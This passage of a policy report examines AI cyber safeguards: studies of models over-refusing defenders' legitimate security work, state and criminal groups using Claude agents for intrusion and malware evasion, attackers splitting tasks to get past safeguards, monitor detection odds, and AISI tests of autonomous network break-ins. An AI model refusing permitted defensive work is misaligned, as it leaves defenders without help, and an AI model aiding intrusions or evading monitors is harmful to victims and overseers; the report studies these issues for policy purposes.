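Saebo and colleagues don't mention a verified-access account when describing their tests. Their results therefore apply to people who haven't applied for access or didn't qualify, and we can't use them to judge how much the restrictions hinder approved testers. The difference between the two groups could be large, as it was when OpenAI tested Astra on proofs of concept with and without Daybreak Blue.

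Someone should repeat the benchmark with an approved account at each tier. If approved users get nearly everything they ask for, developers can help defenders most by making approval quicker and easier. If the filters still interrupt approved users, more approvals won't solve the problem.

The benchmark also covers only finding and exploiting flaws, not reading logs, investigating break-ins or analysing malware, which take up much more of most defenders' time. Each model attempted each request only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

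### Student defenders and the models of 2024

An older study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), covers more of this everyday work. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused most often (19.5%) and the open-weight Llama least often (6.6%).

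| Students' task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

It is odd that hardening comes first, since it is among the most defensive kinds of security work. The way Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests may explain this. They checked each request for keywords against a list of categories and assigned it to the first match. A request that mentioned both malware and hardening would have counted as malware analysis, so the hardening category holds only requests that matched no earlier category.

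The researchers also used text patterns to detect refusals, and counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Three of them checked 200 responses by hand. The automatic method agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time, but it labelled 50% of the responses as refusals, while the three researchers labelled 35%. So the true rates are probably lower than those in the table. We can't simply scale down the table's rates, because refusals were much more common among those 200 responses than in the full set.

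Some of the refusals may not have been mistakes. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Everyone in the competition had a legitimate purpose, but a model had no way to confirm that.

Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). These percentages imply that only about 135 of the requests mentioned authorisation, and those requests may have been riskier in other ways. Saebo and colleagues found that stating a purpose can make some current models more willing to help and others less willing. Either way, a developer that wants its models to take authorisation into account has to verify that authorisation outside the conversation.

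The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced these models and rely much more on separate filters. Campbell and colleagues also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have given some evidence of whether refusals made the students worse at defending. They report no result for that comparison.

### Hugging Face's investigation

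In July 2026, refusals interrupted the investigation of a real attack, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The responders wanted a model to work out what had happened from the log of more than 17,000 events that the agents left. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the control channel, and the commercial models they tried first blocked these requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

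The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and keys that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Anthropic classes incident response and reading logs as benign, so Fable should have helped. The likely reason it didn't is that the log was full of real attack material, and a filter can't tell from that material whether a responder or an intruder submitted it. Fable might well have helped with an ordinary log.

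It's harder to tell how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face gives no figure for the delay. The switch also had the benefit of keeping the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

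Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Forlini's article mentions verified access. Applying for it during the incident would have been little use, because the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and even now Anthropic aims to decide on applications for defensive work within two days. Organisations that expect to need a less restricted model in an emergency have to apply beforehand, and those least prepared for a break-in are unlikely to have done so.

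### Researchers who complain, and researchers who leave

Complaints about Fable 5 began as soon as Anthropic released it in June. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had redirected routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8.

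Anthropic said that such switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom don't work in security. If 2% of sessions involved security work (an invented figure) and Fable 5 handed over every one of them, Anthropic's statement would still be true. To show how much defenders are affected, a developer would have to publish the rate for security work alone.

Some critics accepted the strictness as temporary. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, found that even asking for secure code could trigger the safeguards. But he called this understandable in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, and thought it better to start by catching too much and relax the safeguards later.

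By late July, researchers in the verified-access programmes were complaining too. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) relays TechCrunch's interviews with several offensive security researchers. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said that even inside the programmes, answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. A researcher at a smartphone component maker, who was outside Anthropic's programme, found its tools almost useless once they detected security work.

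Inconsistent refusals may hinder testers more than a strict rule would. A tester who knows that a model will never write an exploit can plan around that, but one whose model sometimes helps and sometimes refuses has to keep a second method ready for every task.

Besides avoiding refusals, researchers also choose local models to keep their findings secret. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) notes that an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so researchers are reluctant to send one to an outside service. Paolo Stagno of the security company Crowdfense finds the verified-access programmes patronising, but his team uses leading hosted models to work out how software functions. It searches for flaws and writes exploits on local models so that nothing leaks, and better verification wouldn't move that work to hosted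 models. Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, uses AI only to understand code and build supporting tools, and finds flaws without it.

Nobody has counted how many researchers have switched. The interviews are a small sample, and several interviewees write exploits for a living, work that developers restrict on purpose. The interviews are good evidence that the restrictions inconvenience some professionals, but weak evidence about defenders in general.

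### What the developers have changed

Anthropic agreed with part of the criticism. When it released Fable 5, it called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal". In August, it announced another way for defenders to use its strongest models. Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. If a product runs the model in the background and gives the user only a patch or a security alert, the user can't ask for an exploit instead. Business customers can now have Claude Mythos 5 scan their own code this way, and security companies are building it into their products.

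This suits predictable jobs such as checking code or sorting alerts. It would suit an investigation like Hugging Face's only if someone had already built a product for that job, but responders often don't know what they will need to ask until they see the evidence.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that earlier interruptions were part of why the company's users wanted to depend less on Claude. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying the figure is an average for Claude Code users, compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Kelly calls it a reduction in false positives, but Anthropic counted all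 interruptions, some of which may have been correct. The figure also doesn't show how much security professionals gained, since most people who use a coding agent are writing ordinary software.

Anthropic widened verified access in October, and OpenAI has revised its programme several times since the first complaints. Both still keep some filters on for approved users. CyberDualEval can't show whether Fable 5.1 solved the problem, because it didn't include any Fable models.

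Complaints continued in November 2026, when techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* described an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting several working days for approval, handing over a passport or ID card, and losing any exemption from data retention, all with no guarantee of being accepted. This is one angry account, but fixing your own code is the kind of task Anthropic considers benign, and it shouldn't require an ID check.

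### What a refusal costs

Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, advises defenders to measure how often models refuse them. That would be a useful start, but a refusal rate is a poor measure of how much refusals hinder defenders. Suppose one team gets 50 refusals a month and spends two minutes sending each request to another model, losing 100 minutes in total. A second team gets only two refusals, but both come during a break-in, and an analyst has to spend six hours doing each task by hand. The second team loses 12 hours while an intruder may still be inside the network.

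How much the restrictions hinder a defender therefore depends heavily on whether the defender has an alternative (u in the earlier calculation). The open-weight models in CyberDualEval succeeded on 62% to 68% of the safe requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of those it accepted. The comparison is rough because Opus 5.5 accepted only analysis requests, while the open-weight models also wrote proofs of concept. Still, it suggests that a defender who can switch to an open-weight model keeps most of the help.

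Switching to an open-weight model is easier for some defenders than for others. Cisco Talos points out that buying the necessary processors can take months, and that most security teams have nobody who knows how to run a large model. Teams can run one on rented cloud servers instead, but capacity without the provider's own filters is often scarce. Cisco Talos also suggests that organisations in an industry could share a model and set its rules together, though they might all need it at once during a large attack.

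Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, concludes that closed models should offer strong cybersecurity skills widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Saxe reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers and have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. This is a good argument for letting everyone use AI to analyse code, read logs and investigate intrusions, since almost every defender does some of that work. The argument is weaker for exploits and new evasion techniques, which only a small share of defenders would request.

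Misplaced refusals are most likely to hurt defenders like the firm that monitors the joinery's records. It reads attackers' commands all day, so its requests can look like an attack. It may have no specialist to set up a local model, and it may not be allowed to send its customers' records to a second AI company. If a filter stops its analyst on the night the gang is copying files, the firm can't switch to an open-weight model in time, because installing one would take a month.

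## Do the restrictions deny the skills to attackers?

An attacker whose request is refused can switch models too, and usually has more time to do so than a firm responding to a break-in. The attacker may also find a public tool, use somebody else's account or do the work by hand. A restriction can still be worthwhile if these alternatives are slower, less reliable or easier to trace than the restricted model.

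### Where attackers have used AI

The best-documented example of a state-backed group using a hosted model is GTG-1002, a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring what it gave access to, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

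The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for penetration testers, and its own software mostly connected those tools to Claude. A model that refused to write a scanner or explain a known attack would therefore have done little to hinder the group. Claude mainly saved the group labour, which let a few people run several intrusions at once. But it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results.

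The accounts Anthropic banned show what less exceptional attackers ask for. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the 832 accounts used Claude for evasion, including 64.7% that disguised files or code and 54.9% that tried to weaken security tools. Few accounts used Claude to move through a network, but the share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this rise.

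Google has reported similar uses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that state-backed groups also used Google's Gemini models to research published flaws and get help after breaking into systems.

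OpenAI's evidence on intrusions is older. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to work on a remote-control program, password stealers and ways to avoid detection. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI saw no evidence at the time that its models had given attackers novel capabilities. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, so they provide little evidence about intrusions.

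In 2026, attackers also used AI to find flaws that nobody had reported. Google identified an exploit for one such flaw and believes an attacker developed the exploit with AI. Google may have prevented its use in a large attack. In September, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that had Claude look for flaws around the clock. The group, whose operators included two undergraduates, found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

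The table sorts these cases by step.

| Step | How attackers used AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapping several targets' networks at once | Anthropic |
| Exploitation | Writing exploits for particular targets; searching for unknown flaws | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Persistence | Creating accounts and registering devices that let the attacker return | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Privilege escalation | 2.4% of the actions recorded for banned accounts | Guru and colleagues |
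| Lateral movement | 0.7% of recorded actions, but common among the riskiest accounts | Guru and colleagues |
| Detection evasion | Disguising malware and rebuilding it after a security product flagged it | Guru and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Command and control | Building the servers and software for the channel | OpenAI |
| Exfiltration | Extracting stolen data and sorting it by value | Anthropic; Anthropic |
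| Final damage | 2.8% of recorded actions, besides the extortion cases | Guru and colleagues |

Attackers have thus used AI at every step, but the reports don't show how many would have failed without it. Each developer also sees only activity on its own services, so it may miss part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

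### What attackers can get elsewhere

Public tools already cover scanning, many known flaws, controlling compromised machines and much of the work of spreading through an ordinary office network. They help less with unknown flaws, unusual equipment and up-to-date security products.

Programs that connect an AI model to these tools are now public too. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent frameworks written for red teams, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that the frameworks gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. But the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

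Open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months in mid-2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February, on 70 narrow tasks such as finding flaws and taking programs apart.

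It did less well on a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and on average kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

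A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cybersecurity time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks about a third to a half as long as those the leading models can. Newer models have since exceeded the trend, so the difference may now be larger.

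Refusals hardly affect the gap. AISI saw few refusals when it tested the open-weight models, and the three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results could be checked. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

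### Can a developer remove one skill?

The developer of an open-weight model may try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

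The removal made the model fail 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%. But that cancelled only 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The rest of the improvement apparently came from material that Moonshot kept, presumably because that material also makes the model better at ordinary work.

Exploitation is hard to separate from programming because both depend on understanding how software fails. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to work out which input causes the failure and what the program does next. An exploit writer does the same analysis, then looks for a way to use the failure. Both also have to run code, work out why an attempt failed and try again. According to The Decoder, AISI regards recent models' hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, a developer can't remove most of the skill without making the model worse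 at finding and fixing bugs.

Evasion looks easier to separate from ordinary programming, because it depends partly on facts about particular security products and the traces they detect. Ordinary programmers rarely need those facts, and they rarely need to know about families of malware and how they hide. A model trained without this material would start at a disadvantage.

However, an agent may be able to replace the missing knowledge with trial and error. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking espionage group, GTG-20006, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. This takes programming skill and a way to test the result, but not necessarily much prior knowledge of the product. Anthropic says that, at least in theory, capable attackers could now get around new detection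 rules faster than defenders can write them.

Removing this knowledge would also hurt defenders, because they learn how malware hides from largely the same text that would teach an attacker. Verified access can't solve the problem, because the model would lack the knowledge no matter who was using it. The knowledge that is easiest to remove may therefore be what defenders would miss most. Attackers, meanwhile, could retrain a downloaded model on the missing material or let the model look it up.

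A single hacking score can't show which skills a model loses when some material is removed. A developer could find out by testing exploitation and evasion separately, before and after the removal. Suitable tests exist, since Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* treats evasion as a separate domain from network attacks and exploitation. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 narrow tasks across the three domains at least once. The case for removal would be much stronger if it greatly reduced a model's evasion score but left its malware analysis intact.

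### Agents that carry out the whole sequence

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls than the one in The Last Ones, which had a deliberately planted way in, while this one has none.

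The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows computers without being told how. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

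The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic endpoint protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is strong evidence that models can plan and complete a long attack, but it is only weak evidence that they can hide from attentive defenders. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

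Even so, the result creates a problem for rules about single subskills. The models received a goal, and no user asked them for persistence or lateral movement, so a filter that checks only what the user writes would miss both. The developer has to check what the model does to reach the goal, and much of that may look like debugging.

The kill-chain argument that defenders need to break only one link is also weaker against an agent that can improvise, because the agent may respond to a ban on one technique by using another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has three routes to the research computers and a filter has an independent 70% chance of blocking each one. The filter blocks all three only 34% of the time (0.7³).

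Long sequences also help the developer, because they offer more chances to notice an attack. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of recognising the attack at each of ten points, it has an 89% chance of doing so at least once. For example, GTG-1002's individual requests seemed legitimate, but Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Guru and colleagues found that the group's most distinctive feature was chaining ordinary techniques together with little human involvement, which a monitor can detect only from the whole sequence.

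### What a delay is worth

The usual reply to the argument from substitutes is that a delay is valuable even if attackers eventually get the skill, because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws.

The lag that AISI measured is long enough to matter. Moody's found a median repair time of 87 days for exploited flaws. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems were repaired every 87 days, about 38% would still be open after four months and 18% after seven. This estimate optimistically assumes that a fix exists from the first day and that slow organisations keep making repairs at the same rate. A delay doesn't help owners who never install updates.

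Events in 2026 are consistent with a useful delay but don't prove one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The rise in attacks that the NCSC described in November began about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so cheap automation explains that rise better than the arrival of Mythos-level skill in open-weight models does.

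Refusals could also make attacks harder by pushing attackers to open-weight models. These are often cheaper to run than closed models, but attackers would have more failed attempts and need more expert attention to rescue them. This matters more for a small gang than for a government, which can hire experts or train its own model. The added difficulty also matters less each time someone publishes a better framework.

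When attackers use a hosted model, its developer can investigate their account activity. After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the affected organisations. A model developer couldn't have done this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. This is a reason to allow and monitor some low-risk requests, since an attacker who is refused may switch to a model that nobody monitors. It applies only where the help adds little to what the attacker can already do, because a developer shouldn't supply a dangerous exploit just to learn who wanted it.

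Stolen accounts make attackers harder to trace. Anthropic reports that one politically motivated attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on other customers' stolen access keys, so the activity mixed with the owners' legitimate traffic. The developer can still detect such an attack from what the account does, but the developer's records may lead to the key's owner instead of the attacker.

Attackers can also split a forbidden task into acceptable parts, and some get past the safeguards altogether. OpenAI has made this harder. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also now monitors high-risk users across a wider range of their activity. The remaining 8.5% is a lot if an attacker can keep trying, so a developer also has to notice failed attempts and act on them.

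Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the eight months to August 2026. Its safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable had been public only since June, few people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. A Russian-speaking criminal group's efforts to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released are better evidence that the strongest models are worth withholding. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model, all of which failed. It had already stolen access to other models, so it evidently didn't consider them an adequate substitute.

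### Which skills a refusal can keep from attackers

Restrictions most plausibly deny attackers the skills that only the best hosted models have. The estimates below assume that open-weight models will continue to trail closed models by four to seven months, but AISI doesn't guarantee that they will. When AISI made its comparison, no open-weight model had yet matched the large jumps in skill that closed models made in 2026.

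| Skill | Can a refusal deny it? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning, ordinary control channels, copying and encrypting files | No | Attackers already have the tools |
| Exploits for known flaws | Partly, for less skilled attackers | Days or weeks for new flaws; hardly at all for old ones |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software | Yes, for most attackers | About four to seven months |
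| Spreading through common office networks | Hardly | Attackers already have the tools |
| Spreading through unusual equipment | Perhaps | Probably months, but nobody has measured it |
| Known evasion techniques | Hardly | Attackers already have the tools |
| New evasion techniques | Partly | Until cheap agents can find them reliably by trial and error |
| A complete, unaided attack on a hardened network | Yes | Perhaps until early or mid-2027 |

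GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so the last estimate, which assumes a lag of four to seven months, would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. The later end of that range is more likely, because open-weight models trailed further on long attacks than on narrow tasks. Networks with attentive defenders may stay out of these models' reach for longer.

The NCSC finds today's attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be built for stealth. If they are, a model's help with evading detection could matter more than it does now, when most automated attackers rely on speed.

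All of these periods begin when a hosted model first gains the skill. A developer that releases the model and takes three months to restrict it therefore loses about half of the delay it could have imposed.

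## What do the rules for other dual-use work show?

Governments were regulating dual-use work long before AI developers had to restrict it. US policy on life-science research lists the experiments it covers, export controls list products, and criminal laws on hacking tools depend mostly on what a person intended and whether the system's owner agreed.

### Experiments that could make a disease more dangerous

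The methods that weaken a virus for use in a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) concluded that nobody could separate legitimate research from forbidden research in advance and in general terms. It proposed that experts review seven classes of experiment before they began. These were experiments that would:

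1. make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
3. make it more harmful;
4. help it spread;
5. change which hosts it infects;
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection;
7. turn it into a weapon.

The sixth class closely resembles detection evasion in hacking. The National Research Council wanted reviewers to judge each experiment separately. It warned that banning such work without assessing it could weaken the country's ability to detect and resist new threats. It also preferred to rely on scientists' own safety committees, because a regulation could not easily define which research was acceptable.

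A federal policy followed in 2012. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the oversight of such research to publications that year about making a highly virulent pathogen spread more easily. The policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to HHS, the US health department. It required federal agencies to review any of this research they funded or conducted, but did not ban it.

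The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) broadened the list of agents. Its first category still covered only research that used a listed agent and was reasonably likely to produce a listed outcome (Virginia Tech, *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

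The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new and more dangerous properties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* of 7 May that the order superseded its version of the policy. The NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for such research. Experts found the order's wording vague and feared it would curtail low-risk studies with large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

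The order set deadlines for a replacement policy, but Reason (2025) reported that they had passed by September without one. Meanwhile, 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies also had to stop.

The replacement came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. One of the seven, again, is helping a pathogen escape detection. The policy covers every biological agent, which the government describes as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. An independent body must review any project that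 might produce one of the seven outcomes before the project can get funding.

The policy doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. It also mostly exempts research done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. Privately funded research is outside the ban for now, although officials are considering further rules.

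Lipsitch was less satisfied this time. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying the ways the policy could be implemented "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that the broadly defined categories would hinder the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

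Nobody can yet measure the new policy's effects. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and the suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review body exist. The tuberculosis projects therefore show what happened under the 2025 order, not how the new reviewers will decide.

### Products that help an intruder

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Its members agree on common lists of controlled items and apply them through their own laws. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, they added an entry on "intrusion software". They defined it as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts or alters data or makes a program follow outside instructions.

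The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, which includes technical knowledge. They left the software itself uncontrolled, partly to protect researchers. Researchers objected that an ordinary exploit could meet the definition of intrusion software, so an explanation of how to build one could count as controlled technology. Someone who told a foreign software maker about a flaw, and showed how to exploit it, might therefore need an export licence.

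Wassenaar's controls don't apply to information in the public domain. A researcher might therefore need a licence to report an exploit privately to the software's maker, but not to publish it for everyone, including criminals. This could encourage researchers to publish dangerous knowledge that the controls are meant to keep from spreading.

The US proposal for applying the entry, published in 2015, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the Commerce Department confirmed that it covered penetration-testing products. The department received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical, and went back to negotiate with the other members. Also in 2015, HP stopped sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure about Japan's version of the controls.

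In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from their export controls on technology. Both exemptions apply when the information goes to the people responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident. The recipient is easier to check than the researcher's motives. But neither exemption mentions penetration testing.

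The United States applied the revised entry in March 2022, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports that lets companies send covered products to most countries without applying for a licence. The limits depend mainly on the recipient. Government customers in countries such as China are mostly excluded. Private customers there also face restrictions, but some recipients, including banks and hospitals, have allowances. There are also allowances for disclosure and incident response. Nobody can use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the product will be used on a system without its owner's permission.

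The controls have given governments some power over spyware companies. Italy withdrew a general export permit from the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of another company, FinFisher, over an alleged unlicensed sale to Turkey. But a licence doesn't prevent abuse. Israel, which isn't a member but applies similar controls, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments, and investigators later found Pegasus on journalists' phones.

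### Intent and permission in criminal law

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires its members to outlaw some dealings in hacking tools. Article 6 covers making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for a computer crime, if the person acts without right and intends the program to be used for such a crime. It also applies to passwords, and to possessing a program or password with the same intent.

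Drafters considered limiting Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime to tools made exclusively for crime, but thought that exclusive purpose would be too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal could use. The article explicitly excludes work done for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system, and lets countries opt out of much of the rest of its provisions.

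Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act has no such exclusion. Parliament added the section to the 1990 Act in 2006. It makes it an offence to make, supply or obtain a tool intending it to be used for a computer crime. Supplying a tool "believing that it is likely" to be used that way is also an offence.

The belief test could expose anyone who distributes a tool widely to prosecution, because the developer of a popular free scanner can be almost certain that some user is a criminal. Guidance for prosecutors reduces this risk by telling them to consider whether a tool was made solely for crime, is sold through legitimate channels and is widely used for lawful purposes. But researchers then have to rely on a prosecutor's judgment rather than a legal exemption.

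Germany adopted a similar offence in 2007, and some researchers took their tools offline or moved them abroad. In 2009, the country's Constitutional Court rejected complaints about the law because it interpreted the offence narrowly, which reassured researchers. The offence applied only to programs made or modified with criminal use in mind, not to every program a criminal could use.

In the UK, the larger dispute is about unauthorised access itself. A researcher who looks inside a criminal's server to find and warn victims may break the law, because the criminal hasn't authorised the access. The CyberUp campaign, which includes security companies, wants a statutory defence for researchers acting in the public interest. The main objection is that criminals would also claim the defence. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at how to create such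 a defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards.

| Approach | What the rules list | Whom or what they exempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-science research policy | Outcomes of experiments, until 2025 combined with particular pathogens | Medical countermeasures and most computer-only research | The 2025 order led to 40 suspensions, about half on tuberculosis |
| Export control | Systems for making and operating intrusion software, and technology for developing it | Disclosure and incident response since 2017; many recipients under the US exception | Four years passed before members added the exemptions, and eight before the US applied the entry |
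| Criminal law | Dealings in tools with criminal intent, or in the UK with a belief that crime is likely | Authorised testing under the Budapest Convention; in the UK, prosecutors use discretion | German researchers withdrew tools; UK researchers are still seeking a defence |

### What AI developers could borrow

Developers could define a restricted act by both the subskill and the target, just as the 2012 and 2024 research policies named both a pathogen and an outcome. A rule that requires the owner's permission before a model spreads between live machines, but not on a practice network, already does this.

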